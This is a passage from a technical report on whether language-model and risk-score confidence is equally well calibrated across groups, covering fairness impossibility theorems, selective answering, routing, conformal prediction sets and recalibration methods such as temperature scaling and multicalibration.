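| Under 40 | 1,028 | 0.928 (0.887–0.948) | 0.096 |
| 40–54 | 1,073 | 0.924 (0.905–0.936) | 0.115 |
| 55–69 | 1,938 | 0.897 (0.875–0.914) | 0.138 |
| 70–84 | 1,598 | 0.887 (0.860–0.906) | 0.136 |
| 85 and over | 719 | 0.868 (0.825–0.892) | 0.173 |
| Women | 3,329 | 0.918 (0.904–0.927) | 0.114 |
| Men | 3,027 | 0.897 (0.874–0.913) | 0.144 |
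| Black | 1,391 | 0.929 (0.903–0.942) | 0.114 |
| Asian | 225 | 0.923 (0.895–0.943) | 0.141 |
| White | 3,761 | 0.892 (0.873–0.906) | 0.138 |
| Hispanic | 511 | 0.822 (0.774–0.923) | 0.129 |
| Other | 468 | 0.915 (0.883–0.937) | 0.125 |

ECE was nearly twice as high in the oldest patients as in the youngest. The differences by sex and ethnicity were much smaller, and calibration was worse for White patients than for Black patients. Shafiq and colleagues report intervals for AUROC but not for ECE. The AUROC intervals overlap for both sexes and for every pair of ethnic groups, but this overlap does not show that the model works equally well for them. The interval for Hispanic patients is too wide to tell whether it does. Each patient contributed dozens of predictions, so the number of patients is a better guide to precision than the number of predictions.

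How the researchers chose test cases is a more serious problem for the age result. For each outcome, they kept every patient who had it and an equal number who did not. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk, and ten of them have the outcome. Keeping those ten and only ten of the others raises the observed rate to 50%, so a calibrated model appears to be wrong by 40 points. This distortion can differ by age. In the test data, the outcome was present in 26.5% of cases from the youngest patients and 59.9% of cases from the oldest. Shafiq and colleagues warn that their ECEs are not what a hospital would see in an ordinary mix of patients, and they call the group results descriptive. The rise in ECE with age is a good reason to test the model on such a mix, but it does not yet show that older patients would get less reliable risk estimates.

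### How far the findings extend to users

These studies mostly vary the person described or the language, and provide less evidence on whether confidence is equally reliable for different users. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* comes closest to testing this, but it only had models play people of different races, genders and ages. GPT-4o's gap between confidence and accuracy was nearly the same for every role. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 were underconfident in every role, and their confidence varied more between roles than their accuracy did.

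The results for gender are also mixed. Sabir and colleagues grouped sentences by the pronoun a model predicted and found that calibration was worse for female pronouns about as often as for male ones.

The evidence is strongest for worse calibration outside English, because several research teams found it with different models, tests and ways of measuring confidence. The gap ranges from almost nothing in Qwen3 to 18 points in Llama 3, and differences in difficulty may explain much of it. For sexual orientation, there is good evidence of a small loss of accuracy on medical questions and weaker evidence of an increase of about one point in ECE. The findings on race and age each depend mainly on one study of risk scores. Researchers have studied dialects less. Belebele includes several regional varieties of Arabic, but the main results of *Beyond the Final Layer* do not compare dialects of the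 same language.

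## What equal calibration does and does not guarantee

If a model's confidence is calibrated within every group, about 80% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right in each group. A clinic that sends patients only the answers with confidence of at least 0.8 can expect at least 80% of those answers to be right in each group. But the clinic may answer far fewer questions for one group than for another, and hold back a far larger share of that group's right answers. Some difference of this kind is almost always unavoidable when the model is more accurate for one group than for another.

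### One threshold, two groups

Suppose a model answers 100 questions from patients in group A and 100 from patients in group B, always with a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5. It gives 0.9 to 80 of the answers for group A but to only 30 of those for group B. It is perfectly calibrated in both groups, so 90% of the answers at 0.9 and 50% of those at 0.5 are right. The clinic releases every answer above 0.8 and passes the rest to a nurse:

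| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 82 | 62 |
| Answers released | 80 | 30 |
| Released answers that are right | 72 (90%) | 27 (90%) |
| Right answers withheld | 10 of 82 (12%) | 35 of 62 (56%) |
| Wrong answers released | 8 of 18 (44%) | 3 of 38 (8%) |

The signed gap and the ECE are zero in both groups, so neither would reveal any of these differences.

Which group is worse off depends on what happens to the withheld answers. If the nurse replaces them with answers that are right 95% of the time, then on average group A gets 91 right answers and group B gets 93.5, but group B has to wait for 70 answers, compared with 20 for group A. Without a nurse, group A gets 72 right answers and group B gets 27.

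### Three conditions that conflict

The main theorems came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defenders of the tool replied, also correctly, that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race.

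Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that such conflicts are almost inevitable. They consider three conditions, each of which someone had proposed as a form of fairness. For model confidence, the outcome is "the answer is correct", and a group's base rate is the model's accuracy for that group. The conditions then become:

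- confidence is calibrated within each group;
- right answers have the same average confidence in both groups;
- wrong answers have the same average confidence in both groups.

The proof needs only a little algebra. Let a be the model's accuracy for a group, y its average confidence in right answers and x its average confidence in wrong ones. Calibration makes average confidence equal to accuracy, so

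a × y + (1 − a) × x = a, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = a/(1 − a).

If x and y are the same for both groups, the left side is the same, so the accuracies must be equal too, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which satisfies the first equation for any accuracy. In the example, the average confidence for group A is 0.851 in right answers and 0.678 in wrong ones. For group B, it is 0.674 and 0.532. On average, the model is slightly more confident in its wrong answers for group A than in its right answers for group B, even though it is perfectly calibrated for both.

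The first exception, x = 0 and y = 1, is called perfect prediction. For model confidence, this means that the model gives a confidence of 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, not that it is always right.

The second exception is equal accuracy, which makes the three conditions compatible but doesn't guarantee that they hold. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for both groups. It gives all of the first group's answers a confidence of 0.7, but gives half of the second group's answers 0.9 and the other half 0.5. The model can be perfectly calibrated for both groups, but a threshold of 0.8 would release half of the second group's answers and none of the first group's.

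Kleinberg and colleagues also show that all three conditions can hold approximately only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to scores from any source, so a human judge faces the same conflict.

The equal-accuracy exception is more attainable for language models than for the risk scores used in courts, because developers can make a model more accurate for group B, while the designers of a risk score can't change how often defendants reoffend.

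### What happens at a threshold

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a similar result for decisions that use a threshold. If v is the share of released answers that are right, then

share of wrong answers released = a/(1 − a) × (1 − v)/v × share of right answers released.

Let a be the share of a group's answers that are correct, and v the share of its high-confidence answers that are correct. The share of wrong answers that get high confidence then equals a/(1 − a) × (1 − v)/v × the share of correct answers that get high confidence. With v = 0.9 in both groups, this is 0.82/0.18 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.88 ≈ 0.44 for group A and 0.62/0.38 × 0.1/0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.08 for group B. If v is the same for two groups but a differs, the other two shares can't both be equal across the groups unless v is 1.

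Chouldechova applied the formula to 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If COMPAS's high-risk ratings had been right equally often for both groups and had identified the same share of reoffenders in each, COMPAS would still have rated Black defendants who didn't reoffend as high risk about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who didn't.

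Calibration doesn't guarantee that v is equal either. If all the answers above the threshold have a confidence of 0.95 in one group and 0.85 in the other, calibrated confidence means 5% of the first group's released answers are wrong and 15% of the second group's. The clinic's threshold only limits the expected error rate among released answers to 20% in each group.

### Keeping calibration and one other condition

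A developer might keep calibration and require only one of the other two conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) studies this compromise, assuming that nobody can improve the predictions for either group. Under that assumption, the only option is to make the confidence less informative for the better-served group. The paper's method picks some of that group's predictions at random and replaces each with the group's base rate, which preserves calibration.

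Suppose half the answers for group C have a confidence of 0.9 and half 0.3, while for group D half have 0.9 and half 0.5. If both groups are perfectly calibrated, the average confidence in right answers is 0.750 for C and 0.757 for D. To close this gap, the method has to replace the confidence of one in eight of D's answers with 0.7. This also widens the gap for wrong answers, because D's average confidence in them rises from 0.567 to 0.583 while C's stays at 0.375.

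Sometimes even one extra condition cannot be met. In the example with groups A and B, giving every answer for group A a confidence of 0.82 would lower its average confidence in right answers from 0.851 to 0.82, still far above group B's 0.674. Pleiss and colleagues had the same problem with COMPAS when they tried to equalise the average scores of Black and white defendants who did not reoffend. On income predictions for men and women, they could equalise one kind of error, but the difference in the other kind grew. The compromise did little harm only on heart-disease predictions for middle-aged and older adults, because the groups were almost equal to begin with.

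Pleiss and colleagues don't recommend their method in most cases. It makes predictions worse for one group without improving them for the other, and it randomly selects which individuals lose information. For COMPAS, they conclude that the most useful change would be to improve predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative features.

### Calibrated confidence that disadvantages a group

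A lender can also use calibrated scores to discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, describe a bank that deliberately uses coarse scores, like those in the earlier lending example, to refuse loans to Black applicants. It scores everyone only by postcode. If most Black applicants live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can turn most of them down. The scores are still calibrated for both Black and white applicants if the two groups default at the same rate within each postcode. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans in certain neighbourhoods.

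A developer could do the same to group B by giving all its answers a confidence of 0.62. The model is right on 62% of them, so it would remain perfectly calibrated, but the clinic would release none of them. The developer could also favour group A by giving all its answers a confidence of 0.82. The clinic would then release all 100, including the 20 that are no more likely to be right than wrong.

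Measures that reward informative confidence can detect this. For group B, the AUROC would fall from 0.68 to 0.5 and the Brier score would worsen from 0.202 to 0.236. Multicalibration would detect it only if one of the tested groups helped to separate group B's more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that inexperience can have the same effect as malice. For example, a developer might train a confidence predictor on signals that are informative only in English, then correct its average confidence separately in each language. Every Swahili answer could end up with nearly the same confidence, yet the model would still look well calibrated in Swahili.

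Broad labels such as "high confidence" can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose half of the answers a service labels "high" for group A have a 95% chance of being correct and half have a 75% chance, while all those it labels "high" for group B have an 85% chance. Answers labeled "high" are then 85% accurate in both groups, so the label is calibrated. But an answer with a 75% chance of being correct gets the label only if it is for group A.

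### The case for calibration and a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel nevertheless prefer a single threshold for everyone, applied to the most accurate risk estimates available. Such estimates are usually calibrated, though Corbett-Davies and Goel base their argument on costs. Suppose a nurse's check costs 1 unit and always catches mistakes, while a wrong answer that reaches a patient costs 5. Releasing an answer that has probability p of being right costs 5 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than the cost of a check when p is above 0.8. If these costs are the same for both groups, 0.8 is the best threshold for each.

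Forcing equal release rates can then hurt the group it is meant to help. To release 80 answers for group B, the clinic would have to include 50 answers with 0.5 confidence. This would save 50 units of checking but add about 25 wrong answers, a loss of 125 units, leaving the group about 75 units worse off.

Error rates can also mislead because they depend on how risk varies within each group as well as on the decision rule. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of a violent offence and supposed that courts detained everyone above 25%. Black defendants who would not have reoffended would have been detained more often than white ones, even though the threshold was the same for both. One way to equalise these rates was to make the risk scores of Black defendants less accurate, until their AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The defendants still detained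 would then largely have been unlucky ones instead of the riskiest.

Petersen and colleagues argue that calibration by group is also valuable because it doesn't depend on any particular decision. A developer can check it before knowing whether a clinic will use a threshold of 0.8 or 0.95, or will instead show the confidence to a doctor. The error rates in the example can't be calculated until the clinic chooses a threshold.

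The argument for a single threshold is weaker when the harm from waiting or from a wrong answer differs between groups, as Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge. If there are few Swahili-speaking nurses, waiting for one might do a patient 2 units of harm instead of 1. The best threshold for Swahili would then be 0.6, and using 0.8 for everyone would make Swahili speakers wait too often. The argument also treats the model's present accuracy as fixed. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) warns that a single threshold can serve an underrepresented group poorly, even when the scores are calibrated.

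### The case for equal error rates or equal coverage

Supporters of equal error rates compare people who have the same outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that if people who will not reoffend get higher risk scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to deserve them. Chouldechova calculates the effect for a simple sentencing policy that gives everyone rated high risk the longer of two sentences. Among people who don't reoffend, the groups' average sentences differ by the gap between the longer and shorter sentences multiplied by the difference in the groups' false alarm rates.

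By the same calculation, if withholding an answer at the clinic delays it by two days, patients whose answers were correct wait an average of 0.24 extra days in group A and 1.13 in group B.

But this argument is weaker for chatbots than for courts. Whether a defendant reoffends is partly up to the defendant, so defendants who don't reoffend have a claim to equal treatment. Whether a chatbot's answer is right depends on the model, and a patient whose answer happened to be right has no better claim to quick service than one whose answer was wrong. For users, the share of questions answered and the accuracy of those answers probably matter more than the two error rates. Equal coverage would give both groups the same chance of a quick answer, but it can do harm unless the model also improves, as group B's extra 25 wrong answers show.

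*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that the answer depends on how people use the scores. In one of its examples, a recommendation system's miscalibrated scores leave one group worse off on average, which makes them discriminatory. In another, a decision-maker uses miscalibrated scores, but no group is worse off. For the clinic, a model that gave 0.92 instead of 0.9 to its most confident answers for one group would be miscalibrated, but every patient would get the same service. Calibration within groups is a sensible first requirement because an evaluator rarely knows every use in advance, but a judgement about fairness also has to consider how the use of the scores affects people.

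### Declining to answer

Letting a model decline its least certain predictions usually raises average accuracy, but it can help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text. On MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, declining half of the examples raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% in the next lowest, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group fell as the model declined more examples.

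Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but distributed them without regard to group. The worst-performing group did better under the hypothetical model, so the real models gave an advantage to groups that already had better results.

These groups partly depend on the correct answer, which limits what the study shows about calibration. For example, one group of X-rays came from patients who had fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device. Suppose a model looks at 1,000 patients without tubes, says with 0.95 confidence that each has no fluid, and is right about 950 of them. It is calibrated for patients without tubes, but it is confidently wrong about all 50 who have fluid. No confidence threshold would separate those 50 from the other 950. Jones and colleagues note that these patients matter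 most clinically because they may be undiagnosed.

If the groups don't depend on the answer, as with patients' languages, calibration within each group rules out the CelebA pattern, because raising the confidence threshold can't lower a group's expected accuracy. The accuracy gap between groups can still widen.

Jones and colleagues remedied this by training the models to be about equally accurate across groups before letting them decline any examples. The training method requires a group label for each example. Declining then raised accuracy in every group and left much smaller gaps between groups. The models were image and text classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ in current chatbots.

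### Sending hard questions to a larger model

Many AI services save money by answering easy questions with a small model and routing the rest to a larger one. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing based on confidence treats languages equally. They paired a small and a larger model from each of three families (Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2) and used three sets of multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured the small model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most probable options. They then pooled the four languages and sent the half of the questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

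The share of questions that reached the larger model varied by language. Across the nine combinations of model family and test, the gap between the highest and lowest shares ranged from 3.43 to 30.33 percentage points, and was largest for Qwen3 on Belebele. English most often had the lowest share, averaging 44%, compared with 51% to 53% for the other three languages.

The researchers then tried equal quotas, sending the least confident half of the questions in each language to the larger model. This removed the gap by design and hardly changed overall accuracy. The change in accuracy was not statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. Of the other two, accuracy fell by 0.69 points in one and rose by 0.38 points in the other.

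Equal quotas mostly helped English, which already had the highest accuracy. English accuracy rose from 61.1% to 62.5% on average, while the other three languages, which had accuracies between 48% and 52%, each lost up to about half a point. The accuracy of the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations, stayed the same in three and rose in one. Giving English less access to the larger model was therefore not clearly unfair, since the small models were already more accurate in English.

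Low confidence also doesn't always mean that a larger model would help, because the larger model may get the question wrong too. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a test of knowledge and reasoning, both models were wrong on about two thirds of the questions. The small models' confidence was barely better than chance at identifying the mistakes that the larger ones would correct, with an average AUROC of 0.51. A perfectly calibrated small model could have the same problem, since calibration concerns only its own answers. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so routing between stronger models might work better.

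A router that doesn't use confidence can also treat users differently. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) examines routers that estimate difficulty from the length and readability of a question, which can vary with the style of English a person writes. It separates the disparity that the router causes from any bias in the underlying models. The equal-quota comparison does something similar for languages, because the models stay the same and only the routing changes.

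### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction is a common way to have a model give a set of answers that probably includes the right one, instead of a single answer with a confidence. To build sets that include the right answer 90% of the time, an evaluator could take 99 multiple-choice questions with known answers and note the probability the model gave to the right option in each. If the tenth-lowest of these probabilities is 0.15, the set for each new question contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as the new questions resemble the original 99.

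Researchers call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", which is different from the share of questions a model answers. In *With Malice Towards None*, Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) proposed that coverage should be equal for every group, and achieved this by setting a separate cut-off for each. They tested the idea on predictions of how much medical care people would use, given as ranges instead of sets. With one cut-off for everyone, the ranges contained the true value for 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Separate cut-offs brought both figures to about 90%, but made the average range 15% wider for white people than for non-white people.

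Romano and colleagues consider the objection that giving some groups wider ranges than others is unfair. They reply that a wider range accurately shows that the model's predictions are more uncertain for a group, and that hiding this would remove a reason to collect better data. This is a good argument for reporting the range, but it doesn't show that people will make equally good decisions with a wider one.

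Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested that with 600 people. Participants identified occupations from photographs, occupations from short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some had no help, and others saw prediction sets with either one cut-off for everyone or separate cut-offs that equalised coverage. The researchers measured how much the sets raised the odds of a correct answer for each group of people in the photographs, biographies or recordings, and divided the largest improvement by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means that the sets helped with every group equally:

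| Task | Groups | One cut-off | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in photographs | Age | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Occupations in biographies | Gender | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Emotions in speech | Gender | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalising coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks. In the photograph task, it cut the largest difference in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 occupations. The odds of a correct answer rose by 37% for photographs of younger people and fell by 9% for photographs of older people, although the fall was not statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues explain that reaching the same coverage for a group that is hard for the model requires larger sets, which help people less.

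They recommend making the average set size equal across groups instead. Their evidence is mixed. A third kind of set, which fixed the average size over all questions, had almost the same average size for men and women in the biography task, but its ratio was 1.34, about as high as with equal coverage. Its ratios in the other two tasks were only 1.11 and 1.02. With 50 people in each condition, some of these differences may be due to chance, so a clinic that wants to show prediction sets to its doctors would do better to test how accurate the doctors' decisions become for each group of patients.

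## Correcting confidence, overall and by group

Recalibration uses answers marked right or wrong to improve a model's confidences, without changing the model or its answers. It can apply one correction to all answers or a separate one to each group. Developers can also train the model itself to give better confidences.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling changes every confidence with a single number, the temperature T:

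1. Convert the confidence c to log odds, ln(c/(1 − c)).
2. Divide the log odds by T.
3. Convert the result back to a probability.

A temperature above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. With T = 2, the method takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. The square root of 19 is 4.36, and odds of 4.36 to 1 give a confidence of 4.36/5.36, or 0.81. For the 100 marked answers used earlier, the results are:

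| Original confidence | After T = 2 | Accuracy | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.813 | 0.80 | +0.013 |
| 0.75 | 0.634 | 0.65 | −0.016 |
| 0.55 | 0.525 | 0.60 | −0.075 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.11 to 0.4 × 0.013 + 0.4 × 0.016 + 0.2 × 0.075, or about 0.03. The Brier score falls from 0.2165 to 0.204, which is now better than the 0.21 from setting every answer's confidence to the overall accuracy. But the answers with 0.55 confidence were already underconfident, and the correction makes them slightly more so, because one temperature can't raise some of these confidences while lowering others.

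Evaluators usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on the marked answers. Here that temperature is about 2.04. No temperature can change a stated confidence of exactly 100%, because its log odds are infinite, so evaluators have to cap such figures below 100% first. Guo and colleagues, who popularised the method for neural networks, called it the simplest and fastest they tried and found it was often the most effective.

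### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* gives the formula, which for log odds z is

corrected confidence = 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)).

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes temperature scaling as a simpler version of Platt scaling, with a = 1/T and b = 0. In Platt scaling, b can raise or lower all the log odds by the same amount. For the 100 answers, the best values are about a = 0.37 and b = 0.26. They change the three confidences to 0.80, 0.66 and 0.58 and cut the ECE to about 0.01.

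Isotonic regression corrects confidence using the step function that fits the outcomes best in squared error, provided that the corrected confidence never falls as the original rises. It doesn't assume a particular curve. The evaluator starts with the accuracy at each confidence level. Wherever accuracy falls from one level to the next, the evaluator merges the two levels and gives both their combined accuracy, repeating this until accuracy never falls. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the result as binning in which the data determine the edges of the bins.

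In the example, accuracy already rises from 0.60 to 0.65 to 0.80, so isotonic regression uses these values as the corrected confidences. If 14 of the 20 answers at 0.55 had been right, their accuracy would have been 0.70, above the next level's 0.65. Isotonic regression would then give both levels a confidence of (14 + 26)/60, or 0.67.

### Testing a correction on new answers

Isotonic regression gives the 100 answers an ECE of zero because it copied their accuracies, so this result doesn't show how well it would work on other answers. If the true accuracies were 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60, the accuracies in a sample of 100 answers would typically differ from them by about 6 percentage points. A correction copied from that sample would therefore have an ECE of about 0.06 on a very large set of new answers.

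An evaluator should fit the correction on one set of questions and measure it on another, keeping all versions of a question in the same set. An evaluator who compares several corrections and keeps the best needs a third set for the final measurement. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that a small set can make a correction's guarantee too weak to be useful, and that the correction may need changes if the questions change.

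A correction fitted on one set of questions can make confidence scores worse on another. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) fitted a simple bin-by-bin correction for Qwen3-8B on the short-answer questions of PopQA, where the model was right 21% of the time. They then applied it to MMLU, where the model was right 83% of the time. This raised the Brier score from 0.233, the score without any correction, to 0.439. A correction fitted on other MMLU questions lowered it from 0.233 to 0.137.

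### Why the ranking stays the same

A strictly increasing correction keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC in the example stays at 0.605. The unchanged order also explains why Grimbly's corrections, which cut ECE in African languages, didn't let the models answer more questions at the English error rate.

Isotonic regression is not strictly increasing. When it merges two levels it creates ties, which can change the AUROC a little.

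Temperature scaling can change how answers rank by confidence when an evaluator applies it to the probabilities of several options instead of to a single confidence. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.52, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16 on one question, and 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on another. The model is more confident in its answer to the first question, but a temperature of 2 reverses the order by lowering its confidence to 0.38 on the first and 0.44 on the second. Its accuracy doesn't change, because the most probable option on each question stays the same.

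### A separate correction for each group

A single correction can't remove a difference between groups that have the same confidence but different accuracy. In the earlier medical example, a model gave 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.8 and was right on 82.5% of the 800 English ones and 70% of the 200 Swahili ones. Any correction that uses only the confidence must give all 1,000 answers the same new confidence. Fitting separate corrections for English and Swahili would give the English answers a confidence of 0.825 and the Swahili answers 0.70.

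Separate corrections need enough marked answers in every group. If a model gets 70% of 200 marked Swahili answers right, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 64% to 76%. With only 20 answers, the interval runs from about 50% to 90%, so the correction might do more harm than good. A compromise is to fit one formula to all the answers, with a single slope and a separate shift for each group. Detommaso and colleagues tested a version that can handle overlapping groups. It makes each group's average confidence match its accuracy on the marked answers, although overconfidence at some confidence levels can still offset underconfidence at others.

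The developer also has to know which group each new answer belongs to. A question's language is easy to identify, but a patient's religion or sexual orientation is harder because the question may not mention it. Guessing these traits would introduce new errors, and asking about them would mean collecting sensitive information just to adjust a score.

Some people will object to using such an attribute even when it is known, since two patients who differ only in religion could get the same answer with different confidence. The argument for using it is that the uncorrected confidence misstates how likely the answer is to be right for one of them. This argument is stronger when the attribute predicts errors and the evidence comes from a large sample.

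A correct adjustment can also make a group wait longer. If the clinic releases answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the Swahili correction puts all 200 Swahili answers below that threshold, so they go to a nurse first. This stops 60 wrong answers from reaching patients but delays 140 right ones. Only a more accurate model, or confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones, would reduce both the errors and the delays.

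### The multicalibration loop

Separate corrections don't work directly when groups overlap. A question in Swahili about a female patient belongs to two groups, and their corrections may disagree. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues solved this with a loop that makes one small correction at a time. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, the steps are:

1. Round every confidence to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1.
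2. For each group and confidence level, multiply the share of all answers that fall there by the squared gap between their accuracy and confidence.
3. Add up these figures for each group, and stop if every group's total is within a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, find the group and level with the largest figure and replace the confidence of those answers with their accuracy.
5. Round again and return to step 2.

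In the medical example, the figure is 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.0005 for English and 0.2 × 0.10² = 0.002 for Swahili. With a tolerance of 0.001, the loop lowers the confidence of the Swahili answers from 0.8 to 0.7 and then stops. The Brier score falls by the Swahili figure, from 0.160 to 0.158.

If female patients were another group, lowering the Swahili confidences would change that group's figures too, so the loop checks every group again after each update. Before rounding, each update lowers the Brier score on the marked answers, and that score can't go below zero. Detommaso and colleagues use this to show that the loop ends even with rounding.

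The corrected predictor is more complicated than the original (*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, 2023). A developer has to save the updates as a list and apply them to each new answer in the same order (*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, 2024). The number of marked answers needed for Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' original guarantee grows slowly with the number of groups, but increases about 45-fold when the tolerance is halved.

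The loop can also fit chance patterns, because some combinations of group and confidence contain very few answers. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes to reduce this. Their version adjusts the confidence scores of all answers above or below a threshold together, so each update uses more data. It adjusts those scores with a fitted curve instead of shifting them all by the same amount. It also stops when the Brier score on a separate set of answers no longer improves, or when the next update would affect too few answers.

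### Gains over ordinary calibration

Detommaso and colleagues introduced multicalibration to confidence scores for language models. They tested four models, including Mistral-7B, on six sets of questions. For groups, they used clusters of similar questions. The average Brier scores on three of the sets were:

| Correction | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.476 | 0.377 |
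| Platt-style curve, no groups | 0.228 | 0.204 | 0.173 |
| Original loop | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 |
| Improved loop | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Nearly all the improvement came from ordinary calibration. The original loop did worse than the Platt-style curve on all six sets, and the improved loop did only slightly better than the curve on most of them. On MMLU, the researchers also measured squared calibration error within 16 subjects, this time using groups that a language model labelled. Averaging their figures over the subjects gives 0.091 without correction, 0.027 with the curve and 0.023 with the improved loop.

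*When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, also found that multicalibration is often unnecessary. Hansen and colleagues ran about 40,000 experiments with ten models on eight datasets of tables, images and text. Models that were already calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated across groups too. Multicalibration also requires setting aside answers that could otherwise help train the original model, so, for a fair comparison, they let the uncorrected models train on those answers as well.

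On some tasks, ordinary methods such as isotonic regression gave better calibration across groups than holding back data for a multicalibration step, according to a summary of that study in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026). But the largest language models in the study had 90 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots.

It is sensible to fit one correction for everyone first, then measure each group's signed gap on new answers. That correction is enough if the groups are equally accurate at each confidence level, but a separate correction for each group is worth trying if the gaps are larger than chance would explain.

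### Using the model's reasoning

Fedorova and colleagues found larger gains from grouping answers by how the model had reasoned. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a second model, Gemma 4 31B, answered ten yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or took back an earlier claim. Gemma's answers defined overlapping groups for the loop.

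One result shows why this can help. After a correction by topic, answers to computer security questions with confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning presented several answers as plausible, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The groups were small (34 and 53 answers, inferred from the published percentages), but a difference that large is unlikely to be chance alone.

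The Brier scores on new questions were:

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One for all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The simple correction applied to all answers still accounted for 65% to 86% of the total improvement.

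Adding the reasoning groups improved the Brier score but didn't clearly improve calibration by topic. On MMLU, the average squared calibration error across topics was 0.008 with topic groups alone and 0.010 with topic and reasoning groups together. The gain therefore came mainly from separating right answers from wrong ones within a topic, which a correction based only on confidence can't do.

On PopQA, applying one correction to all answers left the worst topic with a squared calibration error of 0.436, equivalent to a typical gap of 66 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Correcting by topic reduced the error to 0.090. Correcting by reasoning alone reduced it to 0.192, so a developer who can't use group labels may still be able to remove part of a gap between groups.

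This method needs answers marked right or wrong, the model's written reasoning, and a second model to read that reasoning. Using a smaller second model, Qwen3-4B, gave smaller gains. The researchers also tried grouping by simple text features, such as length and the number of hedging words. Combining these groups with topics gave a Brier score of 0.118 on MMLU without a second model.

The corrections based on reasoning also worked better on unfamiliar questions. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one set of questions and tested them on another, in all 12 combinations. Corrections using both topic and reasoning always beat those using topic alone, and they beat no correction in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was again the correction fitted on PopQA and tested on MMLU.

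### Finding groups nobody named

An evaluator can't correct confidence for a group that nobody thought to check. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a list of features, such as age and country, instead of a list of groups. Its method uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a series of small yes-or-no flowcharts that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. The trees receive the features and the current confidence, so they can find combinations where the confidence is too high or too low. The method repeats this in rounds until log loss on a separate dataset stops improving. If the first round doesn't help, the method leaves the original confidences unchanged.

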